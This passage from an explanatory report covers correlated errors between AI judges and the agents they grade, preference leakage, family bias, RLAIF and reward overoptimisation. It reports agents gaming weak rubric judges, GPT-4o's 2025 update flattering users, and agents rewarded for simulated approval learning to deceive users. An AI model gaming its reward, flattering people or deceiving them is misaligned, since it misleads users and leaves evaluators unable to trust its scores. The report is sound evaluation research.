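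c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The sum runs over the options o. If every question has n options, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1),

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models would choose it both times, so they are right together once and wrong together once, and their error consistency is a perfect 1. For CAPA, observed agreement is

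½ [(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4)] = 0.61.

Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so c_exp = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Comparing the second model with itself gives a CAPA of only 0.09 because the model is so unsure of its answers. A higher CAPA can therefore mean that two models are more alike or just that they are more confident, so it helps to check CAPA results against a measure that ignores confidence.

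### Judges without an answer key

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour similar models, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used CAPA to measure similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Models more similar to the judge received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84.

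Accuracy explains much of that correlation, because accurate models resemble an accurate judge and also deserve high scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The lowest figure, for Llama 3.3 70B, has an error range of 0.03 to 0.60.

A model that judges without an answer key has to compare each answer with the one it would have given, so it will pass a mistake that it shares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions that they had got wrong themselves. A judge weaker than the agent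 can therefore miss some of the agent's failures and report others that did not happen.

The study of nine judges controlled for accuracy imperfectly, because it used accuracy on multiple-choice questions while the judges marked written answers. Goel and colleagues noticed that assistant models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families did better when writing their own answers than their multiple-choice results suggested. Five of the nine judges came from those two families, so other models in the families may have deserved some of the extra marks they received. This is less likely to explain the results for the small Llama and Ministral judges, whose correlations were 0.65 and 0.60.

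### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The lower rows of the table show how this rate varied with each characteristic of a pair of models.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
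| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of same basic architecture | not available | +7.6 points |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation above average accuracy | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

These rates help estimate how many failures an evaluator misses when it grades answers by comparing them with its own. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator was wrong on 55% of the agent's failures. If it gave the same wrong answer as the agent in 60% of those cases, it would pass 33% of the agent's failures. If it instead chose among three wrong answers at random, it would pass 18%.

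Choosing a judge from another company would help only a little, since sharing a developer added 2 to 7 points to shared-error rates that were already far above chance. Models from different companies can also give nearly identical wrong answers. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

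Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers design wrong options to catch particular mistakes, and some options are nearly right. Two unrelated people taking the exam would therefore also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. The 60% figure shows that the models often make the same errors, but it doesn't measure how much of this comes from similar training.

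### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Both research groups found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on a second exam. Error consistency and a version of CAPA that ignores confidence also rose, so the models' growing confidence can't fully explain the trend.

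The rise was steeper among assistant models than among base models. For example, the CAPA between the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 0.04 for the base models and 0.17 for the assistants. This may be because developers train their assistants on similar instructions and answers. But assistant training also makes models overconfident, which would raise CAPA by itself.

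Mislabelled questions are another possible cause, because they make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer. Suppose 2% of the official answers in a four-option exam are wrong, and the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models each know 60% of the answers, they will give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong. That figure rises to 68% if they each know 90%, and both models will have actually answered correctly on more than half of the questions where both are marked wrong.

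Goel and colleagues' results by difficulty are evidence against mislabelled questions being the main cause of the similarity. Mislabelled questions should be among the hardest, since good models appear to get them wrong, but similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. However, this check averaged over models of all abilities, and mislabelling should inflate similarity most among the strongest models. Correcting the answer key and repeating the comparison would be a better test.

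Noise in human ratings can also make models' errors look more correlated than they are. In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, any noise in it enters both errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, the errors would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the noise in the two models' ratings were independent.

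### Confident errors in newer judges

Developers have since replaced the models in those studies, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in judges from autumn 2026. The judges marked essays, chatbot replies and dialogues against rubrics (lists of criteria), and the researchers compared their verdicts with human ratings. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were ordinary language models. Two others, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text.

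The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident errors on graded scales and checked how three language models judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time and as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%. These expected rates are based on how often each language model gave that verdict on other items with the same criterion and human rating, which makes them a fairer baseline than random choice. Replacing the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies lowered the rates only to 94.8% and 79.8%.

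Not all of these were clear errors. Human raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors with more than one rater. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubrics left out. On six of the seven sets of graded items, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. A company that wants its judge to predict customers' opinions would still care about such differences, but it might be able to fix them by explaining the conventions.

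In one exception, a set of learners' essays, the language models repeated the Decider's most confident errors no more often than expected. They were still wrong on all 36 verdicts, and on 20 they were further from the human rating than the Decider was. A measure that counts only identical wrong answers can therefore miss a failure that every judge shares.

These results also limit how much a developer can expect to gain from an evaluator that only looks different. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and some of its training labels came from a model in the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, so it probably has more in common with ordinary judges than its output suggests. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

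### Training on a judge's own writing

An agent can also pick up a judge's style from its training data. Developers often train agents on conversations written by another model, and they may later use that model or a closely related one as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this overlap. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They then gave pairs of students the same new questions and asked the models that had supplied the training data to pick the better answer.

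For two students i and j, let W(i, i) be the share of comparisons that student i wins according to its own teacher, and W(i, j) the share it wins according to the other student's teacher. If M_i is the average of these two win rates, the preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(i, i) − M_i) / M_i + (W(j, j) − M_j) / M_j].

If each student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other teacher, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

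The researchers then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data. The students were based on the small model Mistral 7B, and their training data came from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
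| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

If two students are equally good, 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher, while 2.8% means about 51% and 49%. The decline suggests that more distantly related models are safer judges. However, the judges from the older series were also weaker, and a judge that chooses more randomly produces win rates closer to 50% regardless of its preferences. The table also covers only one pair of teachers.

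The score varied widely between pairs of models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, it was −0.1% for one kind of student and 1.7% for another, while every pair that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. GPT-4o and Llama may have had no preference for their own students, or they may have shared the same preferences, so that each favoured both students equally. The score can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the two judges with each other.

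The positive scores are probably not due to better answers, since both judges evaluated the same ones. Surface features seem to explain a good part of the scores. In a repeat with newer judging, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when it removed their formatting. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on answers from models trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred those answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them, and a prompt meant to reduce the bias did not help.

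The bias was weakest for mathematical questions and stronger for writing and programming. In customer service, a judge assessing an agent's tone would therefore be more at risk of bias than one checking whether the agent quoted the right refund. The bias also depended on the training method, and the score was only 5.2% when students learned from the teachers' comparisons of two answers instead of copying the teachers' answers.

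### Preference for the same family

A judge may favour its own family even without such training. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking whether a Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers more wins than other judges gave the same answers. Checking only whether the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers more wins than other answers would be misleading, because Qwen's answers may be better.

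Judges from four model families compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge rated its own answers. The table shows the share of the available support that each family's answers received. The last column gives the misleading measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others.

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from other judges | Corrected preference (points) | Misleading measure (points) |
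|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased, although the misleading measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest. The real quality of the answers probably doesn't explain the corrected preferences, because all the judges rated the same answers. The preference also did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on the comparisons where two annotators agreed.

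Familiar wording may partly explain why judges preferred answers from their own model family. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability of those in other answers. Controlling for this reduced the preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Answer order was a bigger problem. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues counted these as ties, which probably also hid some family preference.

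*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026), a study of feedback on short stories, compared judges in the same way to check its evaluation, but reported a different result for Qwen. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, but the Qwen judge gave its own family 2.8 points less than the other judges did. Both studies used Qwen 2.5 models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the preference does not seem to be a fixed property of the family. Some of the feedback came from models the researchers had trained for this task, which may have changed the models' style. Differences this small could also be noise, as the researchers gave no margins of error.

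The Gemma judge also marked Llama's feedback down by 5.1 points, a larger bias than any of the three judges showed in favour of its own family. Excluding judges related to the model they were scoring would not have removed that bias.

### Crossing simulated customers with agents

All six studies deal with judges and finished answers, but a simulated customer also influences the conversation that produces the answer. A customer model from the agent's own family might phrase its requests in a way that is easy for the agent to follow, or approve the wrong lamp because it misreads the product description in the same way as the agent. Scores on τ-bench vary with the customer model, but only one agent was tested, so the scores can't show whether a simulator is easy for every agent or only for agents from its own family.

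To separate these, researchers would need to test agents from several families with simulators from the same families, using every combination. Shi and colleagues did cross six simulators with six systems in 2019, but those simulators were built from rules and small networks. With two families, A and B, let S(A, B) be the success rate of agent B with simulator A, scored by a program that checks the database. The same-family advantage is

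½ × [S(A, A) − S(B, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B)].

Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of the customers simulated by A and 72% of those simulated by B. Agent B succeeds with 74% of B's customers and 70% of A's. Each agent does better with its own simulator, by 8 points for A and 4 for B, so the average advantage is ½ × (8 + 4) = 6 points. If A's customers were easier for every agent, both agents' success rates with them would rise by the same amount, and the average advantage would still be 6 points.

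Such an advantage would show that related models work together better, but not that failures are hidden. To test whether failures are hidden, researchers would also need each simulated customer to report whether it got what it asked for. They could then take the conversations that failed according to the database and compare how often customers simulated by related and unrelated models reported success. They would need to make the same comparison for a separate judge.

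In this experiment, some people would play the customer with every agent, to show whether related or unrelated simulators give success rates closer to those with human customers. Others would check the failures, remove those caused by errors in the task, and record which of the rest people also tend to miss. If related models, unrelated models and people all miss the same failures, those failures are probably just hard to detect. If mainly related models miss them, similarity between the models is the better explanation. The model families should also be about equally capable, so that a difference in ability isn't mistaken for an effect of relatedness.

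The simulated part would be affordable. Suppose unrelated customers miss 50% of failures and related ones miss 57%, a gap about as large as the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require roughly 800 failures of each kind. If agents fail in a quarter of conversations, that means about 3,200 conversations between related models. With four families, each of the 16 combinations would need 800 conversations, for a total of 12,800. More would be needed if the same few tasks kept producing the failures. Conversations in the original τ-bench experiments cost less than a dollar each. Testing four agents with people on the scale of Zhou and colleagues' study would add about 2,000 human conversations, which would probably cost the most.

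## AI feedback in place of human ratings

An AI judge's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because the agent learns from them. In an early comparison, people liked the results of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as much as those from human feedback. In several experiments from 2026, however, the reward kept rising after the answers started to get worse.

### From two answers to a reward

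RLAIF starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample two answers from it to the same prompt, then show both to a feedback model along with a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer". The feedback model gives a probability to each choice, for example 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B. After many thousands of such comparisons, developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

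P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities are close to the feedback model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to write answers with high scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the same steps, but people make the comparisons. Developers can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each answer during training.

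### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to train a chatbot to be harmless. The researchers wrote 16 short principles and used them in two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model chose the less harmful answer in each pair. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

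Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than an earlier one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and not much less helpful. It also hardly ever gave evasive answers, which the earlier chatbot often gave.

The comparison was not entirely fair to human feedback because the standard had changed since the older chatbot's training. The earlier raters had chosen the more harmless answer, which rewarded refusing to discuss a subject. For the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The change also illustrates an advantage of AI feedback, since developers can rewrite a principle and relabel the data without hiring raters again.

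With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### What people thought of the results

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI and human feedback directly. They trained small versions of the PaLM 2 language model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. A much larger PaLM 2 model usually supplied the AI feedback. It judged every pair of answers in both orders to reduce the effect of which answer came first. Human evaluators then ranked answers from the trained models and from the starting model.

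| Comparison | First model's wins, summaries | First model's wins, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a model of the same size against starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by a small judge against starting model | 74% | 66% |

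The table shows no statistically significant differences between AI and human feedback. In a separate test, evaluators considered 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The last two rows matter most for shared errors. A model of the same size as the agent still gave useful feedback. In the helpful dialogue test with direct scoring, the judge was an exact copy of the starting model, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. So an agent can improve with a judge that has the same knowledge it does. But these are average preferences, which don't show whether any particular mistake became rarer. Evaluators who missed the same mistakes as the judge would not have penalised them either.

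### Principles and rubrics in current training

Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that it plays a crucial role in training. It lists several Claude models among its authors, so models have contributed to the principles too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals that cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written specification and popular with users. It does not specify which of these signals come from models.

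Published research is more detailed about rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call training on rubrics a standard method for tasks without checkable answers, such as medical advice. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7. According to *EvoRS* (2026), researchers have moved from broad principles to rubrics for individual questions, and some now update the rubrics as the agent changes.

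Using an AI judge can be very cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps with a small model. This low cost makes it easy to keep training for longer than the judge's accuracy justifies.

### When more training makes answers worse

Overoptimisation is hard to measure with human raters because tracking true quality throughout training takes a great many ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the answers with the gold model.

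They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

averaged over answers y from the optimised model π. An answer that has become 20 times as likely contributes log 20, or about 3. With d = √KL, the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed two curves:

- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
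- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. The first curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, the optimised model is worse than the initial model, whatever its proxy score.

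For the best of n answers, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.99 with 16 candidates, peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the first curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because selecting on a noisy score inflates the score but still raises quality, as in the earlier calculation with 16 candidates. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. Methods that train no separate reward model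 have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve fits them too.

How long training can safely continue depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain over the starting model is at most

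σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million adds only about 38%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted a law of this form closely.

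Both studies measure quality by the gold model's score. With AI feedback, training on more comparisons brings the reward model closer to the AI judge's preferences, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for their set-up to represent people. If the proxy and gold models share a fault, an agent that exploits it scores well with both, and the curve doesn't show the loss in actual quality.

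### Rising scores and falling quality

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in rubric training. They trained Qwen3 models with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and regularly had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from other benchmarks. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

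A judge that is always too strict would lower the whole curve but wouldn't make it turn downwards. The stronger judge might have given lower scores because the agent's style changed, even if quality didn't, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers became more uniform and formulaic. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step makes any one shortcut less reliable for the agent, but it only reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

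Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. During training, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check all three panel members rejected.

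| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected by the panel | Science: new credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise alone doesn't prove that the agent was learning to exploit the judge, because the judge's random errors also make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements run out. Better evidence comes from an outside medical benchmark, where the agent trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

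The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but for much the same reasons. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely touched on the right topic. A better judge would therefore reduce these errors but probably not eliminate them. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge made a cruder error, giving credit to answers that simply claimed to be correct. Scores fell when a model regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims.

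Even an accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric. The three panel models preferred the medical agent trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained agent's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, so it's less certain that people would share its overall preference.

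These two studies are not fully independent, since both involved researchers at the company Scale AI and used the same weak judge and rubrics from the same collection. Other results are more favourable. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes an agent trained on a rubric drawn from experts' knowledge. The agent's gains held when two judges from different model families rescored its answers against a correct answer instead of the rubric.

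Developers may also be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the agent write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it as a warning sign without needing a second judge.

### Whether a related model can correct a shared fault

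Suppose an agent and its judge come from similar models and make the same error about a drug. Whenever the agent happens to write the correct answer, the judge scores it below the wrong one, so training makes the correct answer rarer. On this argument, feedback from a related model can't correct a shared fault and may entrench it.

The argument depends on what kind of error the judge makes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise largely averages out over many comparisons, whereas bias pushes the agent the same way each time. A simple calculation shows the difference. Let p be the probability that the agent answers correctly, and q the probability that the judge picks the correct answer when one of a pair is right and the other wrong. If the agent learns to imitate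 the winners, its probability of a correct answer changes by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability p = 0.4. After one round, a judge that picks the correct answer over a wrong one with probability q = 0.7 raises p to about 0.50, and a judge with q = 0.3 lowers it to about 0.30. A judge that is right only 55% of the time still helps. A judge does harm on cases where it is wrong more often than not, and a judge related to the agent is more likely to be wrong on the same cases as the agent. If the judge prefers the style of its own model family, that would also lower q wherever the wrong answer is closer to that style. If the agent never produces a correct answer, p is 0 and no judge, human or model, can help by comparing its answers.

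Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. This fits the view that a useful supervisor knows something the agent doesn't, but it is a correlation, and learning from labels isn't the same as learning from comparisons.

One reply is that judging can be easier than answering. A model may write a rambling summary and still recognise the better of two, particularly if it can see the original post. Lee and colleagues' result with the same model as judge and agent supports this. The advantage should be large for faults that are visible in the answer, such as rudeness or an ignored request, but small when the model has a false belief about a drug, because recognising the correct answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

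Written principles can also add information that neither model would have used unprompted. Bai and colleagues used principles to specify what the feedback model should value, and changing those principles changed the chatbot's behaviour. Principles work best when the fault concerns what the agent should do, such as when to refuse. They help less with factual errors unless someone writes the relevant facts into the rubric. The source of the rubric also matters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a rubric writer trained on human judgments, with a reward when its criteria rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent in training also writes its own rubrics, which could repeat its blind spots, although the method draws on outside evidence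 too.

Giving the judge tools or a reference answer addresses factual faults more directly. A judge that can look up the drug no longer depends on its own belief. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers, who could open the sources cited in scientific answers, with four judge models that could not. When an answer's citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, the researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the models were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Two of the models also strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers had no clear preference. The study did not test the same models with access to the sources, so it can't show how much access would help. Reference answers require someone to know the correct answer beforehand, and open-ended tasks often have no single correct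 answer.

### Ratings from people

Human raters also make systematic errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers in Anthropic's earlier project are a counterexample to the claim that human feedback has low bias, and OpenAI had a more public counterexample in 2025.

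On 25 April that year, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

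The tests before release also relied partly on people. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations looked good, though none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

In the calculation above, q was probably below one half for many users choosing between a flattering answer and a candid one, so more thumbs-up ratings of the same kind would have made the fault worse. The expert testers were people too, but they were paid to consider how the model ought to behave, and they noticed something that users giving quick ratings missed.

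Replacing the users with a judge model might not have solved the problem. Developers train most assistant models partly on human ratings, so a model used as a judge may also have learned to favor agreeable answers. A developer would have to test for this, for example by giving the judge pairs of answers in which the candid one is known to be better.

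## Training agents against simulated users

Training an agent with a simulated user usually makes it better at dealing with that user, but whether it also gets better at dealing with people depends on the simulator. In the clearest comparison so far, agents that practised with a role-played simulator did not detectably improve with people, while agents that practised with a simulator trained on human messages improved modestly. Agents can also adapt to one simulator's habits, and agents rewarded for a simulated user's approval can learn to deceive users to get it.

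Simulated users can still teach useful skills. Li and colleagues describe a project that rewrote precise requests as vague ones, so the agent had to work out what was missing. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to.

### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small assistant (Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters). Each copy practised with a different simulated user in conversations of up to five turns. Training was otherwise identical. All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three were role-played. The basic one had only instructions and an aim, another began with a real user's opening message, and the third had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient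 user. The fourth simulator was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, much as UserLM was.

After each conversation, two judge models scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The judges were told what the user wanted, but the assistant had to find out.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, on a topic they picked from a list. Two unnamed assistants answered each message side by side. The participant chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

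| Comparison | First assistant's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played simulator against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained simulator against basic role-played simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often found the assistant that learned from the role-played simulator thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. They described the one that learned from the trained simulator as more personal and more attentive to context, though some thought it wrote too much.

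Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of about 11 things a good answer should do. Different judge models graded the answers. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with the basic role-played simulator, 56.6% with real opening messages, 57.7% with personas and 61.5% with the trained simulator.

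More realistic role-play therefore produced more than half of the trained simulator's gain. Of the role-play assistants, people judged only the one from the basic version, so they might have preferred the other two to the untrained assistant. WildBench may also favour the trained simulator, because the benchmark's requests come from WildChat, the source of that simulator's training data. This bias is less likely to affect the human study.

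The benefit probably depends on the task. On WildBench, the trained simulator outperformed basic role-play by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in maths or programming. The human study used writing tasks, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most. It tested only small assistants, with one training run for each simulator, so some of the difference could come from luck in training.

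### Larger simulators

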